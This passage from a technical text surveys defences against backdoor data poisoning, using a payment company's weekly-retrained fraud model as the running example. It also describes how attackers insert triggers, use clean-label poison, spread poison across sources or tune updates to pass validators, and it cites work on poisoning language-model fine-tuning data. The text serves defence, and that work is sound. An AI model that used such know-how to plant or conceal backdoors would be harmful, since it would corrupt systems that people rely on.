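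In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much such clean training helps. They trained image classifiers on poisoned data, with triggered images replacing 10% of one class, and then continued training on a smaller clean dataset. The table gives the attack success rate before and after clean training for two of their models, ResNet50 and NasNet.

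| Dataset | Model | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet50 | black square | 75% | 8% |
| Flowers | NasNet | black square | 65% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | faint wave pattern | 90% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | black square | 74% | 9% |

In all four cases, accuracy on clean images stayed the same or rose, so it again did not show that the backdoor had weakened. Clean training did not always work against strong triggers that covered the whole image. Like Souly and colleagues, Truong and colleagues used training data known to be clean, whereas a company that retrains on its customers' transactions can't be sure that the attacker has stopped poisoning the data.

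### BaFFLe, a gate for repeated updates

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) presents a gate designed for models that change in many small steps. The gate is for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a few clients, which train it on their own data and return updates. The server averages these updates to produce the next model. A privacy technique called secure aggregation can hide the individual updates from the server, so BaFFLe examines only the combined model.

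Each validating client receives the new model and a series of recently accepted ones, and runs them all on its own labelled data. For every class, the client calculates two error rates:

- the share of all its examples that belong to the class but receive another label;
- the share of all its examples that belong elsewhere but receive this class's label.

The client then subtracts the new model's error rates from the previous model's. With 10 classes, this gives a list of 20 changes. The client makes the same list for each earlier pair of consecutive models, which shows how much the error rates normally vary from round to round.

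The client checks whether the latest list is unusual by calculating the list's local outlier factor, which compares how far the list lies from its nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours lie from their own. If the factor exceeds the average for the most recent accepted updates, the client votes to reject the new model. When the number of rejection votes reaches a threshold, the server discards the new model and keeps the previous one.

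Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The attacker wanted the CIFAR-10 model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and the FEMNIST model to mislabel an entire class. Ten clients voted in each round, and five votes were enough to reject a model. The table gives the results when the validators used 20 past changes for comparison. The ranges cover different splits of the data between the server and the clients.

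| Who checked the model | False-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 | False-alarm rate on FEMNIST | Poisoned updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% | none |
| Clients only | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | none |
| Server and clients | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | none |

The perfect detection rate comes from only 15 poisoned updates, three in each of five runs, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how many past changes BaFFLe uses for comparison. With 10 instead of 20, it missed every poisoned update on FEMNIST. With 30, the clients alone missed between 20% and 60% of poisoned updates on CIFAR-10.

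In BaFFLe's experiments, none of the validating clients had examples of the attacker's target inputs, so they could detect the backdoor only because it changed the model's errors on other inputs. Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily prevent this, because each client's data is private and different. They tested an attacker who knew the validation rules and adjusted each update until it passed on the attacker's own data. On CIFAR-10, the server and clients together caught every one of these updates, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three divisions of the data.

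The method assumes that most clients in each round are honest, but an honest majority isn't always enough, because some honest clients have too little relevant data to judge the model correctly. If half of the honest clients may be wrong, 10 validators can tolerate at most three malicious ones. BaFFLe also assumes that recently accepted models are clean. To test this assumption, Andreina and colleagues poisoned the model twice before switching BaFFLe on. The early backdoors faded while the model was still changing quickly, and BaFFLe then caught all but one of the later attacks.

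These experiments inserted each backdoor abruptly. An attacker who worked in small steps could widen the range of changes that the validators treat as normal, much as the chaff did in the network detector. Also comparing the new model with a fixed reference would make this attack harder.

The payment company has no independent clients, so the server-only version is the closest it could use. At the false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10, that version would reject 6 to 10 clean candidates a year. The company's larger test set might reduce this number, but training from scratch each week would add more random variation than a federated update does. With only two classes, the comparison covers just missed frauds and legitimate payments flagged as fraud, so a backdoor has few ways to cause a visible side effect. A group of banks that tested a shared model on their separate customers would be closer to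 the original design.

Later work has extended both the defence and the attacks. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) uses neighbouring participants to detect backdoors in decentralized learning, which has no central server. *FedBAP* (2025), another defence for federated learning, cites attacks designed to adapt to defences or make backdoors more durable. BaFFLe's published tests do not cover these newer attacks, so its 2020 detection rate does not reliably predict how well it would detect them.

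## Screening the new training data

The training data must contain the trigger for the model to learn it, even though the gate's tests rarely do. In the payment company's weekly batch, the attacker's 200 transactions are mixed in with 199,800 legitimate ones, and the company can look for them before it tests the candidate. A screening method scores every training example and flags the suspicious ones. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags.

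Researchers have measured these rates mostly on image collections, such as CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 in 200 classes). The rates may not apply to payment records.

### Outliers in the internal representation

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before it gives an answer. An ordinary example gets its label because it resembles the rest of its class, while a poisoned one gets the same label because of the trigger. The two groups may therefore lie apart in the representation even if they overlap in the raw data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a screening method:

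1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and compute their representations.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Flag the highest scores, then repeat the process for every other label.

The score of example i is:

sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here xᵢ is the example, R(xᵢ) is its representation, and R̄ is the average representation of all examples with the same label. The vector v has length 1 and points in the direction in which those representations vary most. The dot product measures how far the example lies from the average in that direction, and squaring it gives a high score to examples far from the average on either side.

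The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker added 250 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The method removes 375 images from each of the 10 classes, so it discards about 3,500 clean images to remove at most 250 poisoned ones.

Small amounts of poison are harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group. If 5% of a class is poisoned, this guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. The attacker's 200 transactions make up 0.1% of the payment company's legitimate class, which raises the required distance to about 77σ. The method may still work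 at smaller distances, but without the guarantee.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, also finds that detection depends on the poisoned share of the target class rather than the size of the whole dataset. If the attacker wanted the company to block payments and got 200 transactions labelled as fraud, those transactions would make up about 17% of the fraud class and be much easier to find.

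Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same kind of representation, taken from the network's last hidden layer. For each class, their method compresses the representations to a few dimensions and uses a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide them into two clusters. K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues offer three:

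- **Size:** clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a very small cluster is suspicious.
- **Fit:** the silhouette score measures how clearly the two clusters separate, and a high score suggests poison.
- **Reclassification:** a new model trained without the cluster classifies its members. If it mostly gives them some other label, they are probably poisoned.

In their experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering almost always separated poisoned examples from clean ones. Later results were less consistent. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested a combination of the two methods on unpoisoned data. The combination raised false alarms in some training runs on CIFAR-10 but in none on chest X-rays, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

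Unequal class sizes cause a more serious problem for the payment company. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of the ten digit classes in MNIST and relabelled triggered images from these small classes as the large one. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poison when the large class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% at 100 times, and 0.1% at 200 times. The company has about 199 legitimate transactions for every fraud, and its attacker also adds fraud-like examples to the large class.

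Both methods need a neural network. A company whose fraud classifier is a decision tree would have to train a network just for screening.

### Predictions on altered inputs

A strong trigger tends to fix the model's answer, so a poisoned example may keep its predicted label through changes that would alter the answer on a clean one. *SCALE-UP* (2023) tests this by multiplying an image's pixel values, which makes it brighter. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, define the resulting score, scaled prediction consistency, as the share of 11 brighter versions that receive the same answer as the original:

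SPC(x) = (number of n from 2 to 12 for which f(n·x) = f(x)) / 11

A score close to 1 suggests that an image is poisoned, but the test fails in two common cases. Pixel values have a maximum, so a faint trigger can disappear as the image gets brighter, and the poisoned image then gets a low score. A clean image of a dark object can stay recognisable at every brightness and get a high score.

Pal and colleagues reduce both errors with a mask that covers the part of the image where the trigger has its effect. Their algorithm searches for a mask that keeps the model's answers on suspected examples stable, uses it to rescore all the examples, and repeats the two steps. The defender does not need to supply clean examples or choose a threshold. The method did little better than chance against DFST, an attack that works through a model's deeper features.

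A payment company can't copy the test directly, because multiplying an amount by 12 produces a different payment and multiplying a merchant code produces a meaningless number. The company could instead replace some fields with values from other transactions and check which transactions the model still approves, but it would have to measure this version's detection rate itself.

### Comparison with verified examples

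*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a handful of training examples that experts have already checked, including at least one they found to be poisoned. The standard CIFAR-10 set has 22 verified images, with two clean ones from each of the 10 classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection converts every image into a representation in which similar images lie close together. For each unverified image, SAGE calculates a weighted average over the 22 verified ones, counting poisoned images as 1 and clean images as 0 and giving more weight to more similar images. It removes the unverified image if the average is at least 0.5.

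The choice of clean examples affects how many clean images SAGE removes. When Han and colleagues picked the examples at random, without balancing the classes, SAGE removed as many as 2,200 clean images.

The company would first have to find a poisoned transaction. It might get one from an investigation into a stolen card, and could then search the current batch and earlier ones for similar records. SAGE is therefore more useful after an attack has been discovered than for the first poisoned batch. An attacker could also make the poisoned examples less alike, though this would make them somewhat less effective. Han and colleagues did not test this strategy.

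### Measured rates and the cost of false alarms

The table gives results for the three kinds of method. The false-alarm rates for spectral signatures and SAGE are calculated from the number of images each method removes.

| Method | Data | Poisoned share of training data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10, small marks | 0.5% | 77–100% | about 7% |
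| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10, small marks | 1% | 99–100% | about 14% |
| Scaled prediction consistency | CIFAR-10, patch | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| Scaled prediction consistency | CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| The same with a mask | CIFAR-10, patch | 10% | 100% | 16% |
| The same with a mask | CIFAR-10, attack designed to evade outlier tests | 0.3% | 90% | 12% |
| The same with a mask | Tiny ImageNet, patch | 10% | 100% | 0.6% |
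| SAGE | CIFAR-10, three attacks without a trigger | 1% | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% |
| SAGE | Tiny ImageNet, one attack without a trigger | 0.25% | 50% | 0.06% |

None of these experiments used as little poison as the 0.1% in the payment example. A backdoor can also keep working after screening finds most of the poison. On a larger image collection with 10% poison, the masked method found 93.5% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time after Pal and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the model.

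The false-alarm rate largely determines how much review work screening creates. For some attacks, Pal and colleagues could find all the poison by accepting false alarms on 20% of the clean images. At those rates, the payment company would flag all 200 poisoned transactions and 39,960 honest ones, or about 40,000 of the 200,000 records. About one flagged record in 200 would be poisoned. At five minutes each, the review would take about 3,350 hours, which would occupy 84 investigators for the full week before the next batch arrived. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would have about 2,200 records to review, which would take four or five investigators a week.

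The company could discard all the flagged records without reading them, but it would lose a fifth of its honest data every week. The losses might not be evenly spread, because a method that flags unusual records could remove the first cases of a new type of fraud.

Reviewing records in groups takes less work than reading each one. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer a summary of each cluster, such as the average of its images. For payments, the summary could list combinations of field values that are much more common among the flagged records than in earlier weeks. The attacker's combination, with 200 copies, would stand out, but an honest new shop with unusual software could produce the same pattern.

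### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features, nobody can tell the two apart from the data. The new shop is an example of this problem.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. But a collection could contain many pictures of cats in hats without an attacker having added them. In the other example, they changed nothing in the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph still made the model classify it as a tennis ball, so an attacker could use the ball as a ready-made trigger.

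Two datasets can be identical even though an attacker added the hats in one and the hats in the other were there from the start. A detector that uses only the data must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one. Similarly, the payment company can't tell from 200 undisputed transactions alone whether they came from an attacker or an honest shop. It would need outside information, such as records of who opened the accounts.

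*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that worked on models nobody had attacked. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

Every screening method relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the model's learned representation. Scaled prediction consistency assumes that the trigger still works when the image gets brighter, and SAGE assumes that unknown poison resembles the known poison.

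*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two common filters on poisoned data for fine-tuning language models. One flags text that is unusually hard to predict, and the other flags examples that the model has trouble learning. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, both caught few of the poisoned examples, because the poisoned text was easier to predict than clean text and easier for the model to learn. In two of the three datasets, reversing the second filter would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly, but a defender would have had to know in advance to reverse it.

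Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption that the attacker can't easily violate without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset among those that appear in the same number of examples. A feature's strength is the change in the model's output on examples with the feature when the training data gain one more such example:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

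Here g(k) is the average output on an example with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. A backdoor has no effect when the training data contains no poisoned examples and a large effect when it contains all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger than the one the attacker chose.

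The method trains many models on random subsets of the dataset, each usually half its size. It uses them to estimate how much including each training example changes the output on every other example. It then searches for groups of examples that strongly support one another's labels and flags the examples that appear in these groups most often.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attack setups on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. After they removed the images their method flagged and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within about one point of accuracy on clean images in every setup. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. They trained 100,000 models for each setup. At one minute per model, a single machine would need 69 days, too long for weekly retraining.

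The assumption failed at first in one setup with 5% poison. Half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned images for the backdoor to work fully, so adding more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the dataset for each model solved the problem. The researchers could see the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, which a company screening real data would not know.

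### Progress since 2023

Newer methods need far less computing. SCR, from Yang and colleagues (2026), trains one model on the suspect data and uses 30 verified clean images per class. For each training image, SCR reconstructs the model's representation as closely as possible from a mixture of the clean ones in its class, then subtracts this reconstruction to leave a remainder that the clean images can't reproduce. If many remainders in a class point in the same direction, and their shared shift is much larger than in other classes, SCR flags the images that lie furthest in that direction.

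In tests of up to 12 attacks on three image collections, mostly with 1% or 5% poison, SCR's average detection rate was above 99.5% and its average false-alarm rate was below 2% on each collection. These results are much better than the earlier ones on CIFAR-10, but they depend on having several classes to compare. SCR measures how far each class's shift lies from the median shift, divides that by the typical distance, and by default examines only classes with a ratio above 10. With two classes, both are equally far from the median, so the ratio can never exceed 1, and SCR, if applied unchanged, would never flag any of the payment company's transactions.

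Lin and colleagues address unequal class sizes by testing each example individually. Their method adds random noise to an example and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, assuming they change less for poisoned examples. It sets the threshold using verified clean data, so the defender can control the false-alarm rate. The method may suit a fraud dataset better, although the experiments used images.

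Methods for other kinds of data have improved too. *TraceGuard* (2026) screens images paired with text. It found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets, while three other filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average.

Most of these improvements depend on having examples that are actually clean. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than random guessing. The payment company should therefore have investigators verify its reference transactions.

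### Poison with correct-looking labels

Human review works best on obvious mistakes, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label poison has labels that look correct. An attacker might make tiny changes to pictures of frogs and leave the label as "frog", so a reviewer who compares the picture with the label finds nothing wrong. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images with altered content but unchanged labels.

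Automatic methods vary more. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack with 100 poisoned images in a class of 800. The method flagged 135 images but, for most pairs of classes, found none of the poisoned ones, even when given the class to search. Khaddaj and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked well against two of their four clean-label attacks and poorly against three of their four attacks with wrong labels. So whether an automatic method will find the poison does not depend only on whether the labels are correct.

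The payment attack is close to the clean-label case. The attacker's transactions look like fraud, but nobody lost any money, so "legitimate" is arguably the right label. If an investigator calls the two account holders, each will be the attacker or an accomplice, and each will confirm the payment. An investigator who reviews the transactions one at a time could therefore clear all 200. The investigator has a better chance of noticing the attack by checking what the flagged transactions have in common and whether their accounts are connected.

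### A clean screening result

A method with a 20% false-alarm rate will flag thousands of records in a large batch, so a clean result usually means that reviewers examined the flagged records and found no poison. The result is only as reliable as that review, so if the reviewers read only a sample, the promotion record should give its size.

A method with a 99% detection rate can still miss nearly all of an attack's poisoned examples if the attack violates the method's assumption, as activation clustering did with very unequal classes. The company therefore cannot assume that it would catch 99 attacks out of 100, or that 200 poisoned transactions give it 200 independent chances to detect the attack.

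The company has to test the method on payment records with a known amount of poison to get a rate that applies to its own data. The approver could then sign a statement like this: "Screening and review found no poison of the kinds this method separates. The detection and false-alarm rates recorded here come from tests on our transactions with 0.1% poison of those kinds."

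## Retraining without part of the data

A team can screen the training data for poisoned records. It can also retrain the model without some of the data and compare the two models' answers. This comparison doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, but it requires more training, and its result depends on which inputs the team uses.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. If D is the data the team already has and B is the new data, then:

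impact of B = error rate after training on D and B − error rate after training on D alone

The team measures both error rates on the same held-out examples and rejects B if the impact is above a threshold.

Nelson and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a spam filter, in an organisation that retrains it regularly on everyone's mail. The attacker sends emails that the organisation correctly labels as spam. In a dictionary attack, each email contains a whole dictionary, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. The filter became unusable when these emails made up 1% of the training messages. In a focused attack, the emails contain words that the attacker expects in one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

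The researchers tested the defence on one email at a time. For each email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages, trained the filter with and without the email, and counted the additional errors, averaging the results over five repetitions. Every dictionary email caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced the number by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values therefore caught every dictionary email without a false alarm. The researchers called these experiments preliminary, and one email has far more influence among 20 training messages than it would in a real mailbox.

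The defence could not distinguish the focused attack's emails from ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues explain that a focused attack affects a future message, so its effects may not show in the messages the organisation already has. They found this nine years before the first published backdoor. The same limitation applies to any method that judges training data by average held-out error.

The payment company could apply the test to its weekly batch of 200,000 transactions, but the backdoor would barely change the held-out error. The test also adds little to the existing gate. If the company trains each model from scratch, the model without this week's batch is much the same as last week's production model, which the held-out test already compares with the candidate.

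Testing individual transactions would take too long. At one minute per training run, testing all 200,000 would take a single machine about 139 days.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Dividing the data by source gives a more informative comparison. In leave-one-source-out retraining, the team trains one additional model for each supplier, using all the data except that supplier's records. It then checks which predictions differ from the candidate model's, as well as whether average accuracy changes.

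Suppose the payment company receives its transactions through 10 partner banks, 20,000 from each, and the attacker's accounts are all at one of them. The company trains 10 additional models, each without one bank's data. The model that leaves out the attacker's bank was not trained on the poison, so it flags most triggered transactions as fraud, while the candidate approves them.

The company needs triggered transactions to see this difference. The held-out set probably has none, and the shadow run has about one. The omitted bank's transactions include all 200, so the company should run both models on them.

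If ordinary retraining changes 2% of answers, about 400 of the bank's 20,000 transactions will get different answers from the two models. The candidate alone will approve perhaps half of those. The attacker's transactions, which all share an odd combination of field values, could raise that number from 200 to 400. Because the candidate was trained on these records and the other model was not, its answers will match their labels more often at every bank. The company should therefore compare the banks with one another instead of expecting no difference at the honest ones.

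Researchers in data attribution, which traces a model's answers back to its training examples, have studied such comparisons mainly to explain predictions. There is little direct evidence of how well the comparisons work at a promotion gate. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, describes retraining without particular examples as a gold standard for measuring their influence. Doing this for individual examples takes a lot of computation. The library's benchmark on handwritten digits required 5,000 retrained models for each of two types of classifier. Leaving out whole sources requires only one model per source, plus a few repeats with different random seeds to measure ordinary churn. Even so, training 10 additional models per candidate would take a lot of computation for a company that retrains thousands of models, as Uber does.

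*Traceprop* (2026) estimates the influence of each source without retraining. On three datasets about loans, credit risk and reoffending, its top-ranked source was correct 57% to 67% of the time, 4 to 16 percentage points better than a simple baseline. On a fourth dataset, about bank marketing, it was correct 48% of the time and the baseline did slightly better. These tests did not involve poison. They suggest the method could help a team decide which source to leave out first, but not that it could replace retraining.

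Another option that takes little compute is to count how many records from each source an outlier detector flags. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adapted a detector this way for two image collections, and notes that outlier detection and data attribution address somewhat different problems. An outlier detector can flag an honest shop that uses unusual software, even if the shop's records hardly affect the model's output for other payments.

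### When leaving out a source fails

An attacker can defeat the comparison by using several sources. Suppose the model learns the backdoor only if the data contains more than 100 poisoned transactions, and the attacker sends 50 through each of four banks. Leaving out any one bank still leaves at least 150, so all 10 additional models have the backdoor. The company would have to leave out two of the four banks at once, and there are 45 possible pairs among the 10 banks. If the attacker spread the same 200 transactions equally across all 10 banks, the company would have to leave out five at a time. There are 252 possible groups of five, and each model would lose half the data.

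The comparison also fails if the additional models start from the weights of a production model that already has the backdoor, because they can inherit it. The company should train these models from scratch and leave out the source's records from every week in the training window.

A team can remove the right records and still miss the effect if it examines the wrong behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor, using several attribution methods to rank the training examples by their influence on the model's ordinary answers. The researchers removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Depending on how the methods measured an answer, the removed examples included between 11% and 22% of the poison, compared with about 10% with random removal. After retraining, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time, almost exactly as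 often as after random removal. Only a measurement of the harmful answer to triggered inputs matched the behaviour the attack had produced.

Attribution is therefore easier after an attack has been discovered. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from a model's anomalous predictions and looks for the training examples that contributed most to them. Once a victim disputes a triggered payment, the company has such a prediction and can trace it. Before promoting the model, the company has to rely on test inputs that may not cover the attacker's target. The omitted source's records are the best test inputs available, but they don't help against attacks whose training examples lack the trigger or the targeted input.

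### Partition voting

Partition voting takes the idea further by training each model on only one small part of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use it to prove how many changes to the training data an answer can withstand. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a number from the contents of each training record, and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
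2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and count their answers as votes.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, using a fixed rule to break ties.

The proof depends on the first step, which assigns each record to a part based only on the record's own contents. Inserting a new record therefore doesn't move any of the others. The new record enters one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. The other k − 1 models have the same training data as before and give the same answers, so one inserted record can change at most one vote.

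Removing a record also changes at most one vote. Altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered record may belong to a different part.

The worst change for the leading answer moves one of its votes to the runner-up. The leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. The number of changes that an answer can certainly withstand, called its certificate, is therefore:

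certificate = (votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, one has to be subtracted from the gap first.

Suppose the payment company trains 50 models that can answer "legitimate", "fraud" or "unsure". For one payment, 38 answer "legitimate", 10 answer "fraud" and two answer "unsure". The gap is 28, so the certificate is 14 if ties go to "legitimate". After 14 changes, the vote could be 24 to 24, and the tie-break would keep the original answer. After 15, it could be 23 to 25, and the answer would change to "fraud". If ties went to "fraud", the certificate would be 13.

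The attacker in the running example inserts 200 transactions, far more than this certificate covers. Withstanding 200 changes requires a gap of about 400 votes, so it needs at least 400 models that all agree. Each would be trained on about 500 of the week's 200,000 transactions. If one transaction in 200 is fraudulent, each model would have to learn about fraud from two or three examples.

Training the same number of models on 12 weeks of data would give each one 12 times as many examples. But an attacker who sent 200 transactions a week would have inserted 2,400 over that period. Covering all of them would take at least 4,800 models, which would bring each model back to about 500 transactions.

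The proof also requires that nothing else connects the models. Each one must train with its records in a fixed order and with a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi also corrected earlier code that mistakenly rescaled the images using averages from the whole training set. If the payment company divided every amount by the average over all transactions, a single inserted record could slightly affect every model.

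### Accuracy and the number of parts

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, because a certificate can never exceed half the number of parts (k/2). But each model then trains on less data and makes more mistakes. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The median certificate is the largest number of images that can be inserted or removed while the vote is still certain to be correct for half the test images.

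| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
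| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On digit recognition, the easy task, a model can learn from as few as 20 images, and the vote is certified against hundreds of insertions. On the harder tasks, using more parts made the median certificate smaller, because inaccurate models disagree, which narrows the gaps between the vote counts. With 1,000 parts, the vote misclassified more than half the CIFAR-10 images, so there was no median certificate.

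Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Training took less time than for the single model because they used smaller networks for the parts. Classifying 50,000 images took between 78 and 119 seconds with 16 parts, compared with about 14 seconds for the single model.

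They suggest estimating the largest usable number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to be accurate. The payment company can estimate the number of examples it needs by training one model on a small sample. If 4,000 transactions are enough, it can use about 50 parts and withstand at most 25 insertions in a week.

A much better general method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits how much poison any learning method can tolerate. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible protection. The conjecture is unproven in general, and a constant factor could still be the difference between covering 25 insertions and covering the 200 the company needs.

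### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate is calculated as if one poisoned record were enough to control a model's vote. Real attacks usually need more, so partition voting can stop larger attacks than the certificate covers. Wang and Feizi put a black patch on some ImageNet training images, gave them a false label, and measured how often the attack succeeded.

| Poisoned images | Large patch, single model | Large patch, vote of 16 | One-pixel patch, single model | One-pixel patch, vote of 16 |
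|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A vote among 16 models can certify its result against at most eight changes to the training data, but it stopped nearly all the one-pixel attacks even with 3,843 poisoned images. It hardly helped against the large patch once 384 images, or 0.03% of the training data, carried it.

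Wang and Feizi attribute the benefit to each model receiving fewer poisoned images. Dividing the data into 16 parts leaves the poisoned share of each part about the same, but cuts the number of poisoned images in each by a factor of 16. The attacks became less effective as this number fell, much as the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share for language models. If the payment company divided its data into 50 parts, each would contain about four of the attacker's transactions. Whether four are enough for the attack to work depends on the trigger and the type of model, so the company would have to test this on its own data.

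### Voting over time

Limiting the number of poisoned records gives little protection if an attacker can easily send more. Wang and Feizi instead limit how long the attack lasts in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023). Their method, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each period and takes a vote among the most recent ones. The company already trains a model every week, so it only has to keep the old ones in service.

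Suppose each weekly model uses only that week's transactions, and the latest 24 models vote 21 to 3 that a payment is fraudulent. An attack that began within the last eight weeks can have affected at most eight of these models. Even if it changed all eight votes, the result without the attack would have been at least 13 to 11 for fraud. This holds however many transactions the attacker sent each week.

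The method relies on dates that the attacker can't falsify. The attacker can choose when to send a payment, but the company records when it arrives.

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on 191,939 news headlines, training a new model each month to predict a headline's category. The best single model, trained on the latest month, was 54% accurate. With 24 monthly models combined, a sizable share of the predictions provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly, partly because the models shared a pretrained language network. The guarantee depends on that network being clean.

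Longer training windows weaken the guarantee. If each weekly model uses the latest 12 weeks of data, one week of poison eventually affects 12 consecutive models, and so half the votes. An attacker who has sent triggered transactions for months could have affected most of the models.

The vote also delays legitimate learning, because the method cannot distinguish a new fraud pattern from new poison. If a new type of fraud appears and only models trained since then recognise it, the older models will outvote them for about 12 weeks. A company that retrains weekly may find this delay too long.

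### Tighter certificates and certified training

Researchers have recently tried to certify more changes with fewer models. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model in the vote can actually withstand. If changing any model's answer in the vote of 38 to 10 takes three false labels, an attacker needs 45 to change the required 15 votes. The answer can therefore withstand 44 false labels instead of 14.

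On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes the method certified with 10 parts was up to 26.5% higher than the standard method certified with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to extremely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model, and covers only attackers who change the labels of existing records. The certificates would not apply to the payment example, because that attacker inserts new records.

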